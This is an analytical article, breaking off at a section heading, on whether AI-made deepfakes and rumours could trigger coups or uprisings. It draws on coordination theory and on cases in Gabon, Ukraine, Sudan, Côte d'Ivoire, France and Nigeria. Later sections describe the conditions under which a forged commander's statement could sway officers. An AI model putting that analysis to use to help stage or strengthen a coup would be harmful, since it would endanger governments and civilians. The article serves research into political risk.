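# How AI could contribute to coups, extremist violence and the overthrow of governments

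## What makes a coup or an uprising succeed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write, speak, generate images and video, recognise faces and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Researchers have begun to ask whether such systems could help people seize or keep power illegally, or push political conflict into violence. Some of the routes they discuss rely on existing tools, such as faked video and automated social media accounts, while others rely on things nobody has built yet, such as armies made up mostly of robots. It helps to judge these routes against how governments fall without AI, which political scientists have studied for several decades.

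### Definitions and counts

The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide list of coups since 1950, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count a coup as successful if the people behind it, or their agents, hold power for at least seven days, even if they lose it later.

In the definition, "overt" excludes plots that never got beyond talk, and "state elites" excludes rebel armies and foreign invaders. Because the target has to be the sitting executive, the definition also excludes self-coups, in which a leader already in office illegally tries to take powers that belong to the legislature, courts or voters, or to stay on past a lawful term. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and seizures of power at the research organisation Forethought, described the usual pattern in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on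 AI-enabled Coups*. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check the presidency. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where the process took years and has no obvious date.

An uprising is collective action, violent or not, by people outside the state's leadership to force out a government or change the regime. Uprisings and coups often happen together. Much of the Arab Spring, the wave of revolts that began in late 2010, combined mass protest with a military coup, as On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* noted after Turkey's failed coup of 2016.

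The *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, is the largest count of coups. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Excluding the conspiracies, a little over half of the 880 events succeeded.

Other lists are shorter, mainly because their compilers counted different things. Powell and Thyne leave out conspiracies and start five years later. Conspiracies are the least reliable entries in any list, since outsiders usually learn of a plot only when a government announces it, and governments have their own reasons for announcing plots. Some events are hard to classify even when the fighting is public. Powell and Thyne have tentatively listed the August 2026 fighting in Niger as a coup attempt, but other observers doubt that the soldiers meant to take power.

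Coups became rarer after the early decades of the Cold War. Powell and Thyne recorded about 12 attempts a year in the 1960s and three or fewer by the 2010s, according to On the Media in 2016. Africa then had a new run of coup attempts. In The African Mirror's *Benin's failed coup*, John Joseph Chin, who maintains another coup dataset, counted 17 there between 2020 and December 2025, 11 of them successful.

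### Why officers follow the likely winner

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects two older explanations of why some coups succeed and others fail. One is that the stronger or more skilful side wins, as in a small battle. The other is that officers decide the outcome as if by election, each backing the side whose cause seems right. Singh tested both against 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants.

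In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) explains why Singh rejects both views. Singh rejects the battle view because the two sides belong to the same army and want to rule the country, which a civil war would ruin. They hold back, and when one side starts to lose, its troops mostly surrender or run. He rejects the election view because officers in Ghana told him that their political opinions had little to do with the side they took. They joined whoever looked likely to win, because they were responsible for their soldiers and wanted to protect their careers.

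Singh instead argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Few officers can see the whole of a coup in progress, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes picking the wrong side as "supremely dangerous". So each officer tries to guess what the rest of the army will do.

An unpopular government can last even when all its soldiers dislike it. Davidson describes soldiers who obey such a regime because each expects the others to arrest anyone who disobeys, an expectation that is correct as long as everyone holds it. A minority of the army can overthrow the government if the majority comes to believe that power has already changed hands. This can happen even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because they have no safe way to meet and find that out.

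Plotters therefore need common knowledge, meaning a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. This is why soldiers in so many coups have gone first to the state broadcaster. In the typical announcement, they say little about their grievances and claim that the matter is settled. Singh told On the Media that such claims are usually premature and are meant to create "self-fulfilling expectations". It matters who makes them, because viewers know that a general who shows his face has staked his life on the outcome. Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by colonels or lieutenants, because generals have more influence over what the rest of the army hears.

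Governments can also defeat a coup by changing people's expectations about who will win. King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform in 1981 to oppose the coup then under way, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off the attack on parliament.

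### An officer's calculation

Suppose an officer in a provincial garrison hears that a coup has begun in the capital. Joining is worth +2 to the officer if the coup succeeds (a promotion, say) and −8 if it fails (prison or death). Staying loyal is worth −2 if the coup succeeds, because the new rulers will distrust the officer, and 0 if it fails. These numbers are invented, but their order is realistic. The officer puts the coup's chance of success at *p*.

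The expected value of joining is 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 8. The expected value of staying loyal is −2*p*. Joining has the higher expected value when *p* is greater than two thirds.

| Believed chance that the coup wins | Value of joining | Value of staying loyal | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | −4.0 | −0.8 | Stay loyal |
| 0.50 | −3.0 | −1.0 | Stay loyal |
| 0.67 | −1.3 | −1.3 | No difference |
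| 0.75 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Join |
| 0.90 | +1.0 | −1.8 | Join |

At 0.75, both choices have a negative value, but the officer joins because loyalty is worse. Joining has a positive value only above 0.8. Between two thirds and 0.8, the officer joins the coup but would prefer that it had never started.

Suppose the garrison has ten such officers, and each initially estimates the coup's chance of success at 0.4. None of them joins, even if all ten think the coup is a good idea. Then a well-known general appears on state television and announces that the army has taken over. The speech is weak evidence about the fighting, since a general who was losing might make the same one. But all ten officers have seen it, and each knows that the other nine have too. Each reasons that the others are now more likely to join and that the coup will probably win if they do, and so raises the estimate to 0.75. All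 ten then join, even if the general was lying about the army's support.

The same claim sent privately to ten telephones would do less. An officer who reads it doesn't know what the other nine have received or whether they believed it, so the officer's estimate might rise only from 0.4 to 0.5, which is too little to act on. Singh made this point about Twitter, which he thinks spreads information well but privately. A rival broadcast can also undo the first one. If the president appears an hour later, visibly free and giving orders, and the estimates drop back to 0.5 before anyone has left barracks, the officers stay where they are.

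The two-thirds figure depends on the payoffs. Suppose an officer gains *a* by joining a winning coup, loses *b* by joining a failed one and loses *c* by staying loyal when the coup wins. The officer joins when *p* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). If officers expect a mild punishment for failure and *b* drops from 8 to 4, the threshold falls to one half. If they instead expect the plotters to shoot loyalists and *c* rises from 2 to 8, it falls to about 0.44. An officer who hates the government may value victory more, and raising *a* from 2 to 6 also lowers the threshold to one half.

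### How far the theory holds

Singh makes the stronger claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter once a coup has begun. Orbach disputes this with two cases from before 1950, when Singh's data start. In Germany in July 1944, officers who had believed the plotters' assurances that Hitler was dead deserted them once the radio announced that he had survived. Both sides assumed that German soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and some senior generals sympathised with them. The revolt had no chance once the emperor ordered the army to put it down, because even the rebels believed his authority was divine.

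I think the German case fits the coordination account fairly well if each officer can predict from ideology what the others will do. The Japanese case is harder to fit, because soldiers who were well placed to win lost because of a civilian court and a shared belief. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, which is a fair reason to be careful about applying the findings to a country like France.

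Orbach and Singh disagree about why Turkey's 2016 coup failed. Orbach argues that the plotters followed Singh's advice by taking a major television station and announcing that they had won, but lost because President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's telephone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh calls the coup a textbook failure because a newsreader delivered an anonymous statement and the plotters left another channel, CNN Türk, on the air. Both accounts are plausible, but Singh's is hard to test because someone can find a fault in the broadcast after any failed coup.

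### Benin, Guinea-Bissau and Niger

In a more recent case, about a dozen plotters under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri captured Benin's national television station on 7 December 2025 and announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon. They also occupied a military camp and, by Chin's account, took the two most senior army officers hostage, but the coup failed the same day.

The plotters in Benin's attempted coup did not capture President Talon. Donadieu's *The shadow of Sahelian juntas behind the attempted coup in Benin* reports that the Republican Guard stayed loyal from dawn and beat off an attack on his residence. A source close to Talon dismissed the plotters as a "small group of people who only control the television" (Vanguard, 2025), and Talon then went on television himself. Because he was free, he could also ask for help. Nigeria sent warplanes, and ECOWAS, the West African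 regional bloc, sent troops.

Chin thinks the foreign intervention convinced undecided officers that the rebels would lose. This is uncertain, because MyJoyOnline reported that loyal troops had already locked down central Cotonou when Nigeria bombed the remaining rebels. If so, those officers probably expected the rebels to lose before the jets arrived.

The failed coup in Benin is good evidence that holding the transmitter is not enough. It is weaker evidence against Singh's view, because any officer in Cotonou could check the plotters' claim of victory and find it false. But the view that coups are battles explains the failure equally well, since a dozen or so plotters faced a loyal guard and an air force.

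In Guinea-Bissau, eleven days earlier, the president had confirmed the soldiers' announcement rather than contradicting it. Soldiers appeared on state television on 26 November 2025, three days after an election and one day before the provisional results were due. A named spokesman declared the president deposed, and the soldiers suspended the media and closed the borders. Castanet's *Another coup in West Africa* reports that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló then told French television "I have been deposed". His statement left loyal officers without a president who still claimed office. His readiness to confirm the coup also made people suspicious, and a civil society coalition accused him and the army of staging a "simulated coup" to stop the results coming out. Nobody has proved the charge. If it is true, the event was a self-coup disguised as a military coup, which will make it hard to classify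 in the datasets.

The soldiers who rebelled in Niger on 29 August 2026 seem to have made little effort to shape expectations. They came largely from units that had suffered heavy losses against jihadist groups. They seized an airbase in the capital, Niamey, took fellow soldiers hostage and fired on other sensitive sites. Accounts conflict on whether they ever held the state broadcaster. A source in the junta told the Financial Times that they did for a while, according to The Insider's *МИД РФ*, but Benin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* (2026) reports that the presidential guard drove them off. Either way, they broadcast no political demand, as allAfrica's *Le putsch militaire et les accusations portées contre les « puissances étrangères »* (2026) noted.

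AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) reported that other soldiers were on their way to the capital and that analysts could not tell which side they meant to support. Singh's theory is about officers in this position, and the mutineers gave them no reason to think the junta was finished. The junta's leader, Abdourahamane Tiani, did not appear in public either. The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026). Africa Corps, a Russian force with an estimated 200 to 300 personnel in the country, broke the deadlock at the airbase by attacking from the ground and the air. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) concluded that the public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to take power.

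In both Benin and Niger, a ruler under attack called in foreign troops. Such troops are largely outside the coordination game, because a Russian or Nigerian pilot has no career in the local army to protect and no need to guess what its colonels will do.

AI has at most a small reported role in these events. During the Benin attempt, accounts friendly to the juntas of Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso posted coordinated messages of support. Kemi Seba, an influencer with 1.5 million followers, hailed a "day of liberation" almost at once. The Beninese sociologist Fiacre Vidjingninou, whom Donadieu quotes, saw an attempt to create a "media fait accompli" and make waverers join. This is the mechanism Singh describes, applied through social media. A false post claiming that all the plotters were dead had drawn about 123,000 views when News Verifier Africa's *All The Soldiers In The Failed Benin Republic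 Coup Have Been Killed* (2025) examined it. Neither Donadieu nor News Verifier Africa attributes any of this material to AI.

The false reports after the Niger mutiny were cruder still. Tamtaminfo's *Niamey sous assaut informationnel* (2026), which takes the junta's side and blames France on thin evidence, lists old footage passed off as new, photographs of fires in another city and doctored screenshots of official statements. None of these requires AI. No one can reliably tell whether a language model wrote a short post, so some of the text in either country may have come from one, but there is no sign that it changed what any officer did. The deception alleged in Guinea-Bissau is of a much older kind.

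### Crowds and their thresholds

People deciding whether to join an uprising, like officers deciding whether to join a coup, have to guess how many others will take part. Someone who wants the government gone may still stay at home, because a protester among fifty runs a far greater risk of arrest than a protester among fifty thousand. A person's participation threshold is the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join. A few activists will turn out alone, many people want to see a large crowd first, and some will never come. Hardly anyone knows anyone else's threshold, and under a harsh government people hide even their anger. Two countries with the same amount of discontent can behave quite differently if only one has enough early protesters to bring out the more cautious. A crowd can also grow without anybody changing their mind about the government,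 if people come to expect that more others will join.

### Where AI could enter

AI might alter this process at four points, and the most discussed is what people believe. An AI-made video falsely showing a coup in France drew 13 million views in December 2025, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025). But a faked report also has to convince officers, who can phone one another to check it. AI might also change who joins, if automated accounts make a movement look bigger than it is or help violent groups find recruits.

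Secrecy protects plotters and hides the public's anger, and it also leaves a government unsure about its own officers. AI software that reads messages and tracks movements could reduce that uncertainty.

Finally, AI might change how many people it takes to seize or hold power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because too much of society refused to cooperate. Singh's theory likewise assumes that each soldier can decide to stay in barracks. Davidson worries that sufficiently capable machines could do the work of people who refuse.

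## Can a faked video or a false rumour set off a coup?

A fake could affect a coup in several ways, which are often confused. The simplest case is a false report that a coup is under way or has already succeeded. If officers believed it, each would expect the others to join, and the report could in principle cause the coup it described.

Someone could also forge a statement by a commander, since software can now copy a general's face and voice from public recordings. The forgery would act on the same expectations, but it would also exploit a real person's authority.

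A forged provocation, such as a fake recording of a president ordering a massacre, gives soldiers or crowds a reason to act. It changes how much an officer wants a coup to succeed, but not how likely the officer thinks it is to succeed.

People may also disbelieve genuine recordings. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is more believable when people know that fakes exist. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials. A commander who faces a genuine video of himself giving an unlawful order can claim that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may delay the trial and force an expensive argument between experts. The same doubt could hurt a president during a coup. Patrice Talon in Benin and King Juan Carlos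 in Spain both went on television to rally their side, which works only if viewers believe the broadcast is real.

### Gabon, January 2019

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and disappeared from public life for months. His government made vague and sometimes conflicting statements about his health. On 31 December it released a New Year's address he had recorded in Morocco, where he was convalescing. According to Reuters' *Gabon arrests four military officers after coup attempt*, he slurred his speech and seemed unable to move his right arm. Many people online, including the rival politician Bruno Ben Moubamba, decided the video was a deepfake and that the government was hiding Bongo's illness or death.

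Before dawn on 7 January 2019, a small group of junior officers from the presidential guard took over the state broadcaster in Libreville, Gabon's capital. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, announced a "national restoration council". About 300 people came out to support the coup, and loyal soldiers drove them off with tear gas. Within hours the security forces had killed two of the plotters and arrested Ondo Obiang.

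The plotters' own words don't fit well with the many later accounts that treat this as the first coup attempt a deepfake scare helped to cause. According to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), Ondo Obiang said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* quotes the plotters condemning those who put on show "a patient deprived of many of his physical and mental faculties". They were complaining about a real film of a sick man. The technical review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) says the plotters claimed that the video was a deepfake, but neither passage contains that claim.

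They also gave reasons unrelated to the video. Ondo Obiang called the country's institutions "illegitimate and illegal", according to African Arguments' *Gabon’s coup may be over, but its many crises are not* (2019). AFP's *Alleged Gabonese putschists accuse brother of president* (2021) reports that the defendants said at their 2021 trial that they had acted to stop a putsch by the president's brother Frédéric, who ran the most powerful intelligence service at the time of the coup. They faced life imprisonment, which gave them an obvious reason to present themselves as the president's protectors, so this account deserves some suspicion too.

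Experts consulted by the magazine Mother Jones in March 2019 could not say for certain whether the video was a deepfake. Deeptrace, a company that built detection software, gave technical advice on the case. Its report *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) says that later forensic analysis found no signs of manipulation and that Bongo had since appeared in public. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his strange appearance to poor health, make-up and cosmetic surgery. The video could still have been manipulated without detection, but Bongo's recent stroke explains most of what viewers found odd.

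MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) concluded that the idea of deepfakes alone had sped up the crisis. This is possible, but nobody has shown that it influenced any officer. A president who disappeared for months and returned with slurred speech would have raised doubts before deepfakes existed. The case is better evidence that a government may be unable to end speculation by releasing a genuine video. Internet Without Borders says the authorities censored almost all the news sites that had criticised the secrecy about Bongo's health, which left Gabonese viewers with little to check the video against.

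A court later sentenced Ondo Obiang and two others to 15 years in prison and acquitted the gendarmes who had joined them, MyJoyOnline reported. Officers of the same presidential guard overthrew Bongo in August 2023. They arrested him hours after the election commission declared him re-elected, and they named General Brice Oligui Nguema the country's leader, according to USIP's *What to Know About Gabon’s Coup*. Ondo Obiang, a lieutenant with a few followers, had asked the army to join him in 2019, but the 2023 plotters had a general and physical control of the president, and they didn't need anyone to doubt a video. In August 2025 Oligui Nguema's government amnestied the participants in both coups, and Ondo Obiang left prison that month.

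### Forged commanders in Ukraine and Sudan

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers published a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) reports that they put it on a Ukrainian news site, and *Face Deepfakes* adds that they also broadcast it on the television channel Ukraine 24. The hackers evidently understood that an order to surrender needs an official-looking channel as well as a familiar face. Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it, and the army fought on. But he was free, able to communicate and already addressing the country every day, which made the fake easier to rebut.

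Sudan has had a wider range of fakes since April 2023, when its army, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group under General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo (Hemedti). *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined how people there reacted to them. In March 2024 a foreign news presenter posted a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to plan an attack on civilians and order soldiers to occupy their homes. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. The recording was both a forged statement by a commander and a forged provocation, since it gave listeners a reason to turn against the army.

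Mohamed classified 106 of the most-liked comments under the post. About 82% expressed distrust and 9% expressed trust. Suspicion that the recording was made with AI accounted for only about 10% of the reasons that distrustful commenters gave, while suspicion of the person who posted it accounted for 37%. Some commenters believed the recording but stayed loyal and defended the order. One argued that the houses stood near military sites, so the army might as well use them.

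The sample is small, and people who comment on X may be quite unlike soldiers in a barracks. Mohamed still reasonably warns that people who reject a fake because they dislike its source may accept a similar one from a source they like. Something similar happened with another recording, from March 2024, in which Hemedti appeared to conspire with civilian politicians before the war. A member of the public had made it, and it was openly declared to be AI-generated, but others shared it as authentic and national television broadcast it. The recording could hardly have started the war, which was already nearly a year old, but it reached the public through the sort of official channel that the hackers in Ukraine had to break into.

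A politician in Sudan also tried to exploit the liar's dividend. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two colleagues was AI-generated. Investigators found that it was authentic, and few commenters had believed him in the first place. Of 105 comments that Mohamed classified, about 91% distrusted his statement and 2% accepted it. Many commenters thought that AI could not yet produce the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices on the recording, an argument that is weaker today than it was in 2023.

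The doubts about Hemedti lasted longer. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread the story that he was dead and that every new video of him was fake. Some said a twin or a humanoid robot had replaced him. Deepfake detection did not support the claim that the videos were fake. But when Beam Reports later surveyed 378 people who had seen a video of him after hearing of his death, 47% distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed uses the term "perceived deepfake" for a genuine recording that viewers think is fake, and thinks many Sudanese believed Hemedti was dead because they wanted it to be true. The term also fits Bongo's address, and most of the people who doubted that address had nothing of their own to hide.

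### Côte d'Ivoire, October 2024 and May 2025

In October 2024, a video spread on TikTok falsely announcing that President Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire had lost power. It used an AI-generated voice over dramatic music and clips of security forces. ADF, a US military magazine, reported that the video had more than 5.9 million views and 35,000 shares by mid-November. Gregory Genevrier, a journalist at Radio France Internationale, debunked it on his podcast and said the comments showed that some users had believed it. A doctored quotation circulated alongside the video, in which Ouattara appeared to say he owed nothing to anyone except France. In the original interview from 2011, he had said "except to the Ivoirians".

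Nobody has established who made the video or why. RFI could not trace its source, though Genevrier described a network of accounts, based mainly in Burkina Faso and Mali, that praise the military governments there and spread false stories about neighbouring countries. ADF's article presents the video as part of a Russian campaign but gives no evidence linking it to Russia. Ouattara stayed in office, and there are no reports of soldiers moving against him.

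The rumours of May 2025 are easier to trace. They seem to have started with Harouna Sawadogo, an activist in Burkina Faso who makes TikTok videos praising the country's military leader, Captain Ibrahim Traoré. The BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* (2025) found that his was the earliest popular post. On 19 May he urged Ivorian soldiers to rise up. An hour later he announced that they had, using footage of gunfire from fighting between India and Pakistan. When the BBC asked for his source, he said that he "prays to God" for Ouattara's fall in a coup.

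Accounts elsewhere in Africa then spread the story in English. The most active belonged to Mehmet Vefa Dag, a Turkish-born political activist in South Africa who had called for a coup in Côte d'Ivoire on 11 May. DAIDAC's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened* counted more than 110 posts by Dag on X and 39 on TikTok between 20 and 22 May, with over six million views in total. Dag linked the rumour to a real event, a violent dispute over the leadership of a taxi insurance company in Abidjan, the country's largest city. On 3 June, long after it was clear there had been no coup, he told the BBC that it had happened and that he was proud of whoever did it.

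Others wanted an audience. Godfrey Otieno, a Kenyan YouTuber, had found that videos about Traoré drew far more viewers than his other work. His report on the coup passed 200,000 views, and he later apologised for it. He said that he earns money from some of his videos and that others in the field use false stories to reach more people.

The BBC mentions AI-generated reports on YouTube, but most of the images that DAIDAC identified were old and genuine. One popular clip showed the 2011 arrest of Ouattara's predecessor, and others showed a protest in Nairobi and Ivorian football fans celebrating a win over Senegal. Dag and others also claimed that the new rulers had cut off the internet, which would have explained why nobody in the country was confirming the coup. NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, recorded no blackout. Two Nigerian publications, Tell and Leadership, nevertheless repeated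 a claim that at least 33 people had died.

People in Abidjan were harder to fool. A Nigerian filmmaker who lives there spent much of 21 May posting pictures of quiet streets. A few hours after users claimed that assassins had killed the army chief, General Lassina Doumbia, the army published a video of him at a public event. Ouattara attended a UNESCO prize ceremony on 22 May. A woman in Abidjan told the BBC she had learned of the "coup" from worried friends overseas. She and others were frightened, but no mutiny followed.

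Côte d'Ivoire's communications minister said the government had traced the rumours to "neighbouring countries" without naming any. The Nigerian fact-checking organisation DUBAWA also classed one of the videos as foreign interference. The BBC found no evidence that Russia or the Burkinabe authorities were involved, although people in Burkina Faso amplified the claims. A state may still have encouraged some of the rumours. Networks linked to the Russian mercenary company Wagner had tried to start coup rumours in Niger in 2023, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies. But enthusiasm for Traoré and the hope of more viewers are enough to explain most of what happened in May 2025.

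In June 2025 a supposed military attaché said in an AI-generated video that plotters had offered her €500,000 to assassinate Traoré. DUBAWA found signs of AI generation in the attaché's image, and no credible news organisation had reported the bribe. The video's maker is unknown. A fake like this is more useful to a ruler than to plotters, because it makes a purge of the army look justified. Two months earlier, Burkina Faso's security minister had accused exiles in Côte d'Ivoire of planning to overthrow Traoré, so many viewers would have found the video believable.

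### France, December 2025

A 17-year-old schoolboy in Burkina Faso made the December 2025 video of a fake French coup. He posted it on TikTok on 9 December and on Facebook soon afterwards. Nichol, a reporter for the British broadcaster LBC, described a fictional journalist in Paris talking about a coup by an unnamed colonel. The Eiffel Tower and a flashing police light appeared in the background. Most reports give about 12 million views, though press coverage collected by the OECD gives figures as high as 20 million. Misbar (2025), an Arabic fact-checking outlet, noted that the same user's earlier fake RFI report of a French coup had received more than 3 million views.

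The teenager told AFP that he had learned to make AI videos from a YouTube course and had turned to fake news because it drew more traffic. He earned seven euros from the video, according to the interview, which Arab News published as *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). The publicity also led at least five people to ask about his coaching, which costs about ten euros an hour. It is less clear whether he had a political motive. He told Le Monde that he was sorry and had not wanted to get into politics, but he told AFP that he had also meant to scare people and didn't regret it because, he said, French media spread falsehoods about the Sahel. He denied belonging to the online group that promotes Burkina Faso's military government.

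At least one head of state took the video seriously. On Sunday 14 December, an African leader whom President Emmanuel Macron did not name messaged him on Facebook to ask what was going on and say he was very worried. Macron said he laughed at first. French officials then asked Meta, which owns Facebook, to take the video down, but the company replied that the video didn't break the rules. heise online's *Fake news about coup* quotes Macron's reaction: "These people are mocking us." He called for laws that would force platforms to remove false content that endangers public safety and to identify the person behind every account.

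Three days after Macron learned of the video, it was still online with a small label warning that someone might have created or altered it digitally. The boy deleted it himself a few hours later, when French journalists began to call him. Meta had been slow with other fakes too. It did not review an AI-generated video of destruction in Haifa during the Israel–Iran fighting of June 2025, although six users reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

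The video posed very little threat to the French government. Anyone in Paris could soon have seen that no coup was under way, and no French unit is known to have reacted to the video. The foreign leader who believed it learned of his mistake by writing to the French president. The dispute with Meta got most of the attention, and it matters for regulation.

### Nigeria, August 2026

The Nigerian fake of August 2026 is closer to what a plotter might want. It showed General Olufemi Oluyede, the Chief of Defence Staff, making partisan political statements. On 27 August Major General Samaila Uba, the armed forces' spokesman, said that it was AI-generated and that Oluyede had made no such statements. He thought the aim was to make the armed forces look partisan.

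iAfrica points out that most earlier Nigerian deepfakes were commercial. Swindlers had used the faces of broadcasters and business leaders to sell miracle drugs and fraudulent investments. A fake of the country's highest-ranking officer is more serious in a country with a history of military rule and an election due in 2027. The headquarters denied it within the week, listed its five genuine channels and warned people against passing the video on.

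Uba did not say who was responsible, and the headquarters announced no investigation. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people believed the video, and there is no report that any unit acted on it. The general in the video did not call for a coup, so even soldiers who believed it had no instructions to follow. The video is more likely to damage voters' trust that the army will stay neutral than to set off a coup. iAfrica also notes that rumours in Nigeria often spread as voice notes in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, in encrypted groups where officials cannot see them and in languages that detection software handles badly.

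### Why no government fell

Most of these fakes reached people who could not influence a coup. The posts about Côte d'Ivoire in May 2025 were mostly in English, although the country's official language is French, and they came mainly from accounts in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa. Six million views in those countries don't change how a colonel in Abidjan expects other officers to act. Even when a video reaches officers, they see it on their private phones and can't tell who else has seen it.

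Officers can also check whether a reported coup is real. A coup needs soldiers at the palace, the broadcaster and the airport, and people who live nearby can see whether they are there. An example with invented numbers shows how much checking matters. Suppose a real coup begins on one day in 5,000, and when one does, an officer has a 90% chance of seeing a video of it. After seeing a video, the officer phones a trusted colleague in the capital. If there is a coup, the colleague confirms it 80% of the time, wrongly reports that all is quiet 5% of the time and otherwise doesn't answer. If there is no coup, the colleague reports that all is quiet 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a coup 1% of the time.

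| How often a convincing fake appears on a day without a coup | Chance the coup is real after seeing the video | After the colleague confirms it | After the colleague reports quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 64% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 15% | 94% | 1% |
| 1 day in 100 | 2% | 59% | 0.1% |

When fakes are very rare, a video alone makes a coup more likely than not. When one turns up every few months, a sensible officer gives it almost no weight, so fakes become less useful as they become more common. Genuine videos lose their value in the same way, which is the liar's dividend in arithmetic. In every row, the call to the colleague does far more than the video to settle the matter. (Believing that a coup has begun is also only a first step, because the officer still has to judge whether it will win.)

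These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The boy in Burkina Faso wanted traffic, and Sawadogo and Dag had no known contact with anyone in the Ivorian army. None of the cases involved plotters who had troops, a plan and a convincing fake timed to help them. Researchers also learn mainly about fakes that spread in public and were exposed, so a forged voice message sent to a few officers in a private group might never come to light. The cases support the conclusion that public fakes don't start coups on their own, but they don't show whether a fake could tip a coup that was already under way.

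### When a fake could matter more

A communications blackout would prevent officers from checking a claim by telephone, but it would also stop most fakes, because a TikTok video can't reach a garrison without internet access. The danger comes when officers can receive a broadcast but can't ask anyone about it, as when plotters control the state broadcaster and the mobile networks are down. Plotters usually claim victory, and a deepfake would let them support that claim by showing the chief of staff agreeing or the president resigning. For a few hours, a convincing forgery might have the same effect on loyal officers as the Guinea-Bissau president's own confirmation that he had lost power.

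A faked video or false rumour can more easily set off a coup when the leader is absent. Talon, Ouattara and Doumbia were all in their own countries and could show themselves. A president in a foreign hospital has to send a video, and the cases of Bongo and Hemedti show that many people may not believe it. If German officers in July 1944 had been used to hearing cloned voices, some of them might have doubted the radio report that Hitler was alive and waited longer before deserting the plotters.

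Meta left the French video up for days, and even a good response, from the Nigerian headquarters, took up to a week. The coup attempts in Gabon and Benin were both over within a day. A correction by a platform or fact-checker would come too late in a coup attempt that short, so the person the fake is about has to answer it quickly, through a channel that officers already trust.

Doubt about recordings could also work against plotters. If a general could later claim that his televised announcement was a deepfake, he would risk less by making it, but it would persuade fewer officers. No plotter in these cases has tried this defence. It would probably fail if dozens of people had seen the plotter in the studio, but it might work if he had only sent a recording.

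### The case that rumour was enough already

A sceptic could argue that none of this needs AI. The stories of Hitler's death in 1944 and of deserting troops in Moscow in 1991 both spread without it. The Ivorian rumours of May 2025 relied mainly on old footage with new captions, and Mohamed found that AI-generated material was only a small part of the disinformation in Sudan. The audience's fear or hope seems to matter more than the quality of the fake.

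The sceptic is mostly right about false reports of a coup. AI makes them easier to produce, and a schoolboy can now make something that looks like a news bulletin, but the recycled clip of the 2011 arrest drew nearly 900,000 views on one TikTok account without that work. The sceptic's argument is weaker for forged statements by commanders. A forged recording can let officers hear a general explain, in what sounds like his own voice, why he has changed sides, which a rumour can't do. Old footage doesn't help much either, because it rarely contains the sentence the plotters need.

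The liar's dividend also has precedents. Politicians called genuine reports "fake news" before deepfakes were common, and rulers have long denied massacres. Deepfakes make such denials more plausible when the evidence is a recording, which is often the only kind that ordinary people can collect. Sam Gregory of Witness, an organisation that helps people film human rights abuses, told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil feared their videos of police killings would be dismissed this way. Such footage can bring people onto the streets, so a government that persuades enough people to doubt it may prevent an uprising without faking anything.

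## How far can AI-made propaganda change political loyalties?

Unlike a false report of a coup, propaganda can keep working after people learn it is fake, because some of those who enjoy it don't mind. The clearest case is the large number of AI-made songs, speeches and celebrity tributes praising Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022.

### Songs for Captain Traoré

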